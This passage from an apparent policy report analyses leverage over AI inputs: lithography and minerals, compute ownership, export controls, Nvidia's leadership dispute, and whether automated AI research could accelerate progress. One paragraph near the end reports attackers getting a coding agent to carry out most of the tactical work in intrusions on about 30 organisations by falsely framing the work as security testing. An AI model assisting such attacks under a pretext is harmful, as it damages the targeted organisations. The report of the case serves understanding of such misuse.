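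| Algorithms | 4 to 10 months | Lag of open-weight models |

The algorithm row leaves out methods that a company keeps secret for longer, and the data row leaves out records of how people use a product, which a rival can't buy.

### A moving target

Gallium stays the same while a country learns to refine it, but lithography and memory keep improving. Suppose a rival is L years behind and each year makes as much progress as the leader makes in v years. It catches up after

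L ÷ (v − 1) years

SemiAnalysis judged that Huawei's best phone processor of late 2025 performed like a three-year-old Android flagship, according to Kwang and Lee's *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*. If China moved 1.5 times as fast as the leaders, it would close a three-year gap in six years. At 1.1 times, it would need 30 years, and at equal speed it would never catch up. At best, CXMT will be making HBM3E in volume when its rivals are already mass-producing HBM4. ASML has raised the power of its light sources from 250 watts to more than 600, and Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* gives its next goal as 1,000.

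A rival doesn't always have to catch up to benefit, though. A Chinese copy of ASML's 2019 machine would lag behind ASML's current ones, but it would let SMIC print fine layers in one exposure instead of several, and make more and better accelerators than it can now.

Even for gallium, the amount a rival would need to produce keeps rising, because demand is growing by about 12% a year. That adds roughly 120 tonnes of demand in the first year, more than Wagerup will produce at full output.

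### Bans pay for their own replacements

Before the controls, Chinese factories had little reason to buy a worse domestic lithography machine. SMEE has been in business since 2002 and still mass-produces only dry machines, which work without a film of water, although the state-run Global Times puts their image quality on a par with foreign ones (*China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in October 2026 that Chinese customers have little incentive to develop substitutes while they can buy from ASML (VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ "trái tim" của cỗ máy EUV*). He has an obvious interest in selling to them, since China accounted for 14% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026. But his argument also fits gallium, where Western companies barely invested in production while they could still get the metal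 from China.

The bans have since drawn more money into Chinese chipmaking tools. Goldman Sachs expects China's spending on chip-factory equipment to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. The research firm Bernstein expects Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market to grow from 28% to 52% over the same period. Together, the forecasts imply that sales of Chinese tools will rise from about $12 billion to $32 billion in two years. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before 2022 and is moving to lines built mostly with Chinese tools. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Kwang and Lee that Beijing can fund all this without worrying about returns, which makes the industry partly immune to sanctions.

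Bans also slow the rebuilding, by cutting off the parts and expertise that a newcomer would normally buy. Reuters' sources said the restrictions had held back Chinese self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the input. For etching and cleaning tools, Chinese companies were already competent and mainly needed customers, so a ban helped them. For EUV, they needed Zeiss's mirrors, which more customers wouldn't provide.

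A holder that wants to keep its leverage could therefore keep selling enough to make rebuilding look like a bad investment. Beijing can do this with minerals by granting export licences, or by cutting prices when a foreign plant is about to open. Washington's changing decisions on which Nvidia chips to allow China to buy have followed a similar logic, but Beijing has refused some of the sales.

### What past forecasts got wrong

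There is no systematic record of forecasts about Chinese chipmaking, but some of the best-known ones were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The Made in China 2025 plan, announced in 2015, came with a goal of making 70% of the country's chips at home by 2025. Outside estimates in the early 2020s put the share below 20%. In 2020, the press reported that SMEE would deliver a 28-nanometre immersion lithography machine by the end of 2021. The first five machines reached customers in 2026, and they came from a company that had absorbed SMEE's team.

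Sceptics have been wrong about how soon China could produce first examples of advanced chip technology. The American rules of October 2022 were meant to stop Chinese factories from making processors at 14 nanometres or below. Ten months later Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. In April 2025 Fouquet predicted that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, but the Shenzhen prototype was already generating EUV light. He may still be right about how long China will need to build a machine that ASML's customers would want to buy.

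Most of the forecasters have something to gain. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. ASML wants investors to believe that it has no rival.

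In these cases China built its first working example sooner than outsiders expected, but reached volume production later than its own planners had promised. Based on that record, a Chinese EUV machine could plausibly make a few working chips by 2030, but it would be very surprising if dozens of the machines were running in factories by then.

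## If AI does the AI research, which input sets the limit?

AI developers already use software agents that write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the next model. If agents could do most of the research, a developer could add researchers by running more copies, each of which needs chips. Power would then shift from the companies that employ the best people to those that own the most compute. But agents might also improve the methods so fast that a fixed stock of chips could do more and more work, which would weaken anyone who controls the chip supply. The outcome depends heavily on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

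### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic says that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully on its own. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

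Anthropic produced these figures itself, largely by asking Claude. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each kind was.

Even if the 26% is right, research may not be going much faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that Anthropic weights the categories by the staff time spent on them. If people no longer had to spend any time on that 26%, the same staff could do

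1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times

as much work. The slowest remaining step then sets the pace. At Anthropic, people checking Claude's code have already become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

OpenAI makes similar claims. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

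Cunningham and colleagues describe a less impressive result from an outside test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human contributors had needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on a single problem, so it is weak evidence about research in general. But a company that hopes to keep turning more chips into more research needs returns that continue at much higher levels of spending.

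Agents also seem to be getting better at judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength. In Anthropic's own tests, its Mythos Preview model made a better choice than the human researcher in 64% of research decisions in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

### When progress would speed up by itself

Cunningham and colleagues worked out the conditions under which AI that helps improve AI would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Each algorithmic improvement usually makes the next one harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. But it also makes the next model more capable, which helps researchers search faster.

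The paper describes each link with an elasticity, here the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%, and adds the two routes together:

total elasticity = (algorithms → pace of discovery) + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → pace of discovery)

Progress accelerates by itself only if the total is more than 1. The growth rate of algorithms is the pace of discovery divided by the level they have already reached. If a 1% higher level raises the pace of discovery by only 0.9%, the growth rate falls. If it raises the pace by 1.2%, the growth rate rises, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

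In other industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more research effort. In AI, the loop through capability, in which better agents do better research, has to make up the difference. Even full automation of AI research might not be enough, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the agents improve.

The loop can also weaken as it runs, if it needs more of something that isn't growing:

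- Human judgement: if agents can carry out research but can't tell which problems are worth working on, extra agents have to wait for people.
- Compute for experiments: new ideas usually need testing, and tests need chips.
- Compute for inference: the number of agents at work depends on how many chips run them.
- Compute for training: some methods pay off only in large training runs. In an extreme example from the paper, capability is the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute, multiplied by training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but anything above 10 adds nothing.
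- Data: a better algorithm may not help a model learn a skill for which there are few good examples.

Developers who couldn't get more training compute would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, so this limit might loosen over time.

Agents will probably help with some parts of model-building more than others, so progress could speed up and soon stall. Suppose a training run costs $100, split equally between two steps, and agents cut the cost of one step by 90%. The total falls to $55. Making that step free would only lower the total to $50, and any further savings would have to come from the other step.

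### A threshold of 15%, an estimate of 9%

To compare their condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three numbers whose product must be more than 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so this number is 1. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. Nobody has measured the last number, the increase in research effort from one extra point of capability, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be:

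1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To reach the threshold, each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach it if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain is probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Studies at the time found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

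4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have taken a gain of around tenfold.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only part of what research needs. But the recent gain may be larger, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is uncertain too. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's guess once post-training is included, the return to research is ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.1, and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year because companies run so many agents, the return is lower and the threshold rises. So the calculation is a reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but it doesn't show how far away that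 acceleration is.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

The strength of the loop also depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. The more a company increased its compute per researcher in response, the higher the elasticity.

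When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in raw calculations, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor at 2.58. At that value, a fixed supply of chips would not stop a growing workforce of agents from speeding up research. When they instead measured compute by the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

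The estimates differ because frontier models grew faster than computing got cheaper. From 2014 to 2024, the cost of a single calculation fell sharply, while the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose sharply and outpaced wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute is measured in calculations, they were shifting toward the input that was getting cheaper, which suggests they could easily substitute compute for researchers. But they may have had no good substitute for compute if the right unit is the large experiment, since they spent a larger share on it even as it became more expensive.

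The estimate near zero assumes that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute, so they based this ratio on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The fixed ratio makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. An error of the same size every year wouldn't affect the result, but nobody knows whether the ratio was stable.

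The higher estimate is also uncertain, because it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. At 0.89, fixed compute would cap the pace of research, but if labour and compute have equal weight, the cap would be reached only at around 300 times the starting pace.

### Would the chip limit bite late?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute would probably not hold back an AI-driven acceleration until its late stages. Critics of the idea often borrow elasticities from other industries. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing implies that unlimited research labour could make AI progress only about six times faster. Davidson thinks that even a limit of ten times is implausibly low, and that the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. The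 table uses his version of the substitution formula, with compute fixed, to show how many times faster progress becomes as research labour grows:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the elasticity hardly matters, but at 1,000 times, elasticities of 0.83 and 1 already give results that differ threefold. Davidson says that values in this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, which is too high a threshold.

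He gives several reasons why AI research should be more flexible than manufacturing. The manufacturing estimates describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, usually where the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold. AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

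Sceptics can answer that small experiments don't settle what works in a large model, and that companies use their efficiency gains to train bigger models, so the number of large experiments stays limited. Davidson replies that the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence about the future, because ten years ago companies may have had more compute than their few researchers could use, and the shortage of large experiments may only recently have begun to slow progress.

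The limits in the table also assume that labour and compute have equal weight. For a company that buys the cheapest mix, an input's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the limit at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to

(2/3)⁻⁵ = 7.6

and at 0.71 it falls from 5.7 to 2.8. Davidson's case therefore needs an elasticity very close to 1, or a future in which labour matters more than current budgets suggest.

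He sees a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute limits, AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year with no new hardware. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a milder outcome more likely. They estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

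### Chips for the agents themselves

Agents need chips to run on, even if they never run an experiment. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, studied this need in isolation. In his model, progress accelerates by itself only if both the share of research tasks that agents can do and the work they do per unit of compute improve fast enough. If only the share of tasks grows, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, and if only the work per unit of compute grows, the tasks left to people limit the pace of progress.

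The work a chip can do at a fixed level of quality grows about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth rates gives 1.07, so each doubling of research effort slightly more than doubles the work per chip. This is just above the 1 needed to keep the loop going. The equivalent figure for the share of tasks is 3.45. But both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for work per chip and 0.60 to 8.22 for the share of tasks.

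Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, a figure he says is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Work per chip was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result.

The estimate of the share of research tasks that AI can do is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length and none above it, so a ten-minute decision about which project to abandon counts as automated long before a week of routine coding. Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could only make compute more of a limit. Even if Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity is right and researchers can easily make up for missing experiments, the supply of chips would still limit how many AI researchers can run.

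### What happens to the value of each input

Chips become more valuable whether or not research labour can replace them. If it can't, the compute available for experiments limits the pace of research, and a country with 16 times as much compute as its rival can keep its lead however many agents the rival runs.

Even if agents can make up for scarce experiments, chips still determine how many agents a country can run. A country with 16 times as many agents as another wouldn't progress 16 times as fast, because some agents would duplicate others' work. If each doubling of agents speeds up progress only 1.4-fold, it would progress about four times as fast. The country with fewer agents could still accelerate as its algorithms improved, so an embargo would delay it but not cap its progress.

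*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this software loop from two slower ones, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. New factories take years to build, so an acceleration lasting a few months would run almost entirely on chips already installed. TSMC and ASML would have little influence over it, whereas a cloud company could cut off a customer immediately.

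The importance of **electricity** would also depend on whether progress kept requiring more chips. If software progress accelerated rapidly, working data centres would matter far more than new ones, which would strengthen host countries' existing control over finished sites. If progress kept requiring more chips, developers would still need electricity for new sites, and today's long waits for it would slow them down.

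**Researchers** would lose their bargaining power if agents could do the entire job, but some could gain a lot before then. If agents did 90% of the work without using any human time, the people doing the remaining 10% could support up to ten times as much research, and companies would have even more reason to pay them the huge sums that the best researchers already get. If companies could still run only a limited number of experiments, the most valuable people would be those who chose the best ones. China's large supply of graduates would count for less whether agents did all of the research or only most of it, because agents could do much of the graduates' work.

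**Data** for much of the work of improving algorithms can be checked, so agents can make it themselves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid progress is likelier in programming and mathematics than across the whole economy, at least in the near term. If agents could keep improving algorithms without more chips, a lack of good examples could become the main limit on how useful AI is in work such as law or management. Experts' answers and records of how people use AI would then become more valuable. If chips limited progress first, data would matter about as much as it does now.

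**Algorithmic secrets** would become more valuable as research sped up only if the company holding them sped up more than its rivals did, which would take more chips or a better model that it kept to itself. If methods improved 100-fold a year instead of threefold, a four-month lead would be worth 4.6 times as much compute instead of 1.4 times. But if a rival's agents helped it catch up correspondingly faster, the lead would shrink to about one month and would again be worth 1.4 times as much compute.

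## Could one state or firm command AI power by holding an input?

To command AI power, a state or firm would have to keep an input from its rivals and also have enough of all the others to build and run frontier AI itself. ASML could stop every new leading-edge chip factory in the world by refusing to sell EUV machines, which lets it bargain for money or policy changes, but it has never built a frontier model. OpenAI builds some of the best models but rents nearly all the chips it uses, so its suppliers could end any lead it gains.

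Clancy and Naugle compare AI with air power. A country that buys foreign fighters depends on the seller for each new generation, and a country that flies from borrowed airfields can lose access to them.

The durations below are rough estimates of how long the customer would need to find or build a replacement.

| Holder | What it could withhold, and from whom | For how long | Cost to itself | Who could retaliate or overrule it |
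|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Chips, tools, rented computing and American models, from any foreign country | Years for new chips | Lost sales, and a stronger Chinese chip industry | China, allies, Congress, courts |
| China | Refined minerals and access to its market, from any country | Months to years, depending on stocks | Lost trade, and new refineries abroad | The United States and its allies |
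| Netherlands | ASML's machines and repairs, from any chipmaker | Over a decade for EUV | ASML's revenue | The United States, China |
| Taiwan | TSMC's output, from any chip designer | Several years | Its main export industry and American goodwill | The United States, China |
| Nvidia | New accelerators, from any buyer | Until the buyer adapts to other chips | Sales, and better-funded competitors | US government |
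| TSMC | Processors and packaging, from any designer | Several years | Its fastest-growing business | Taiwan, the United States |
| A large cloud company | Rented computing, from a laboratory | Until the laboratory finds other chips | Rent | US government |
| A leading laboratory | Its best models, from customers and rivals | Roughly four to eight months | The revenue that pays for its chips | Cloud companies, US government |

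### Companies that make chips

Nvidia's accelerators provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can decide who gets them first, which can determine whether a small cloud company survives. It has less power over Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, and every customer it turns away has a reason to fund a competitor.

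TSMC could do more damage, because it makes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. But TSMC has no AI business of its own to favour, so refusing to supply a customer would gain it little that it couldn't already get by raising prices. It also answers to governments. In June 2025 Taiwan began requiring its companies to get a licence before supplying Huawei or SMIC. Taiwan could in principle require licences for supplying American chip designers too, but it relies on American weapons to deter China.

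### Who has the installed chips

Perhaps 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. Epoch AI has estimated who owns this compute and, more tentatively, who uses it. Its country figures are older and show where the large clusters are.

| Group | Share of world AI compute | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | Chips owned, end of 2025 |
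| Google alone | about 25% | Chips owned, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | 10–15% | Chips used, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 15–20% | Chips used, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta | under half | Chips used, end of 2025 |
| United States | about 75% | Location of clusters, May 2025 |
| China | 15% | Location of clusters, May 2025 |

The five owners' share was 63% at the start of 2024. These figures are imprecise, and a newsletter from Epoch AI puts the current share at about two-thirds. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures chips by the power they draw, estimates from the same ownership data that China has about 11%.

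No single owner is close to dominant. Google's 25% share adds 625 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and Meta's 10% adds 100. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split their 36% equally, the five companies together score about 1,160, well below the American threshold for high concentration. Concentration by country is much higher, with the United States and China alone scoring 75² + 15² = 5,850. A laboratory that falls out with one cloud company can go to another, but nearly all of these companies answer to the same government.

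Owning data centres gives a kind of control that selling chips doesn't, because a cloud company can disconnect a tenant and give the chips to someone else. It can also use its terms of service to decide what research a customer may do or when to suspend an account, which Marciniak calls private governance. He thinks the danger is greatest when the service is essential and hard to replace, and the provider makes its decisions in secret with no effective appeal. Those conditions fit a university or a small company better than OpenAI.

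How much the supply of new chips matters, compared with ownership of the old ones, depends on growth. If the world's stock grows by a factor of *G* in a year, the chips added that year make up this share of the total:

1 − 1/*G*

When the stock of AI chips triples each year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old, so whoever allocates new chips can change who leads within a year. If growth slowed to 1.2-fold a year, new chips would be a sixth of the stock, and the owners of existing data centres would matter much more.

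So far, the owners have mostly chosen to rent out computing power rather than withhold it. Google rents chips to Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equal to about 300,000 H100s, along with part of Colossus 2. The price is up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Laboratories also protect themselves by using several suppliers. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave. But switching suppliers quickly would be hard, since the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

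Google comes closest of any company to being able both to deny rivals computing power and to build frontier AI itself. It designs its own chips, owns more AI chips than anyone else and has a leading laboratory, DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute. If Google dropped its cloud customers and gave DeepMind all its compute, DeepMind would have around a quarter of the world's total, about twice OpenAI's share. That would be a big advantage, but others would still control the remaining three-quarters, and Google would still need TSMC and the memory makers to produce its next generation of chips.

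### Could a laboratory buy up the compute?

A laboratory makes none of the physical inputs, but it might get control of one by outbidding everybody else. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled that year. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and both keep up that pace, after *t* years their share will be

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The two companies' combined share of the available chips would double in two and a half years and pass 80% in five. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration. Once the two companies had absorbed most of the chips, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did, which would mean more than doubling yearly investment from around $1 trillion.

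Even then, they would be renting, and the owners could refuse to renew. A laboratory has its surest hold on its own best models, but rivals tend to match those within months, and the laboratory can't count on keeping control of them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones.

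### Washington and Nvidia

The US government has authority over more of the inputs than anyone else. It licenses exports of chips and design software, has recently restricted what Chinese companies can rent abroad, and can block exports of finished models. It has also taken money and shares from companies that need its help. The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026) lists a 10% stake in Intel and a deal that gave the government 15% of Nvidia's H20 sales to China.

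But selling even one chip model to China requires the consent of several parties. Washington approved exports of the H200 on conditions that included adequate supply in the US, but Beijing restricted purchases. In November, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" some chips to China, including the H200, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

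That announcement came while Jensen Huang was not Nvidia's chief executive. He had resigned on 12 November, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Three days later President Trump publicly argued for his return, then sent members of his administration to persuade the directors. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) reports that the board cited input from people at "senior levels" of the government.

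Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted to do." Huang denies that the president pressured the directors, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Trump also said the directors were easy to convince once Nvidia's share price began to fall, so shareholders may have mattered as much as the White House. There is no public sign that the government used any legal power over the board, and the government might have failed if the directors had refused.

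Nvidia also has influence over the government. Trump said Huang's return was necessary for the prosperity of both Nvidia and the American economy. A president who believes that will hesitate to do anything that could crash Nvidia's shares, such as banning all its sales to China. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the government "sets policy" and Nvidia must "comply fully" (Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026)), but he has spent years trying to change that policy.

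Congress can in principle overrule the president. Democrats take control in January and have promised to investigate the reinstatement. The Republican Senate leader, John Thune, has promised strong export controls. Trump could veto a new law, and opponents would need many Republican votes to override him.

Huang argues that selling chips to China can make it dependent on American technology, while a ban creates competitors. If he is right, denying chips now gives up leverage that the United States could have later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in January that China will build its own chip industry whatever happens, and that American chips only help it in the meantime. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases support Amodei on dependence, because China is restricting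 a product it badly needs rather than coming to rely on it. The limits also mean that allowing sales helps China less than he fears.

### What the allies could gain by leaving

The United States can't keep leading-edge chipmaking out of China without the Dutch government, which licenses exports of ASML's machines, and it can't build frontier AI at home without Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. An ally could therefore weaken the American position by selling more to China or less to the United States.

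Allies are more likely to be tempted to sell more to China. Based on forecasts from Goldman Sachs and Bernstein, foreign toolmakers will sell China about $32 billion of equipment in 2026. An ally that keeps selling after the others stop can pick up their customers, so it gains more by leaving the group as the other members get stricter. Japan's toolmakers could gain this way, as could South Korea's memory makers, which shipped millions of memory stacks to China before the American rules of December 2024. Malaysia earns money from data centres that serve Chinese tenants, so it has little reason to help enforce the American rule on renting.

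The Netherlands has yielded to American pressure several times, and after years of it began restricting exports of immersion lithography machines as well as EUV machines. In January 2024 ASML told investors it did not expect licences to ship its most advanced immersion models to China that year. It expected to lose 10% to 15% of its Chinese equipment sales as a result, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*. ASML could tolerate that loss because it could sell almost everything it made.

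The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would go much further. It would give the US government 150 days to judge whether allies' limits on chipmaking equipment and its servicing match American ones. If they don't, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on the allies' equipment. Lawmakers have attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which makes it more likely to pass. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). He is seeking support from other EU governments.

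A ban on servicing would affect machines China already has, as a ban on renting accelerators affects existing accelerators. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that without servicing, the share of good chips from Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months. A ban would also give Beijing a strong reason to punish the Netherlands, a risk that RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* emphasises.

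Washington could probably force ASML to comply, since the company develops its light sources in San Diego and sells to American chipmakers. But enforcement would be harder without Dutch goodwill, because ASML knows far better than the Commerce Department where its machines are. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China, and ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

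### What Beijing could hold

China builds models close to the frontier, so it meets the second half of the test better than the Netherlands or Taiwan, but it struggles to get enough chips. It can use its minerals to bargain for them. Its other tools include regulatory reviews and pressure on American multinationals that want access to the Chinese market, according to Brian Wong of Hong Kong University, quoted by Hindustan Times. Beijing can also offer rewards. Around the time it extended its pause on the minerals ban in November, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

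No court or legislature is likely to overrule Xi Jinping, but he has reasons to avoid a fight before a major party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip rule goes further.

Open-weight models give China a different kind of leverage. Countries worried about losing American models can run Chinese ones on their own computers. Beijing can't take back a model they have downloaded, but it could stop developers from publishing the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that relying on open-weight models is a more capable option, and a more politically exposed one, than people commonly assume.

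### A coalition, or a state merged with its industry

Several holders acting together could command AI power, even though no single holder can. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, block rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have every step of leading-edge chipmaking and most of the world's compute. They could deny China new chips for years and still build the best models.

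Such a group would be hard to keep together, because its members would have to agree on who may use the models as well as who may not have the chips. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. An ally gets a poor deal if it gives up sales to China and can still lose American AI overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep the ability to run models at home and pool capacity with their neighbours.

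Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government eventually to take charge of the most advanced AI work. The nearest existing arrangements are modest, and none lets officials direct a laboratory's research. The government has a stake in Intel, can name a director of US Steel, and has the final say over idling US Steel's plants. The Pentagon has also agreed to become the largest shareholder in the rare-earth producer MP Materials.

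A government that fully merged with the data centre companies and AI laboratories could deny computing power to rivals and use it itself, at least until it needed the next generation of chips from Taiwan. But most of the people who can now refuse the government could no longer do so. Today a cloud company can sell to a laboratory that the president dislikes, and a laboratory can refuse a government contract. After a merger, the government could cut off its critics at home as easily as its rivals abroad.

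### Does power come from use instead?

Jeffrey Ding's historical cases suggest that leading in an important technology matters less than spreading its use through the economy. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, with many ordinary engineers to run them. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But Americans used computers across more of their economy, and Japan fell behind. On this view, a country could hold the best position in the supply chain and still fall behind one that trained more people to use the product.

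The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages, which are inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products, and they think each has its own speed limit. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, delaying a rival's best model by six months makes little difference.

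The argument is strongest for ordinary economic growth and weaker where a small group can gain a lot without changing the wider economy. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The case is also a problem for supporters of input control, because the attackers got an American company's model to help by falsely presenting the work as security testing.

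Wide use of AI also needs chips, since every additional user takes up some computing. It makes a country stronger, but one that has built foreign models into its hospitals, banks and government offices has more to lose if the supplier cuts it off. That strengthens the supplier's threat unless the country can run a substitute.

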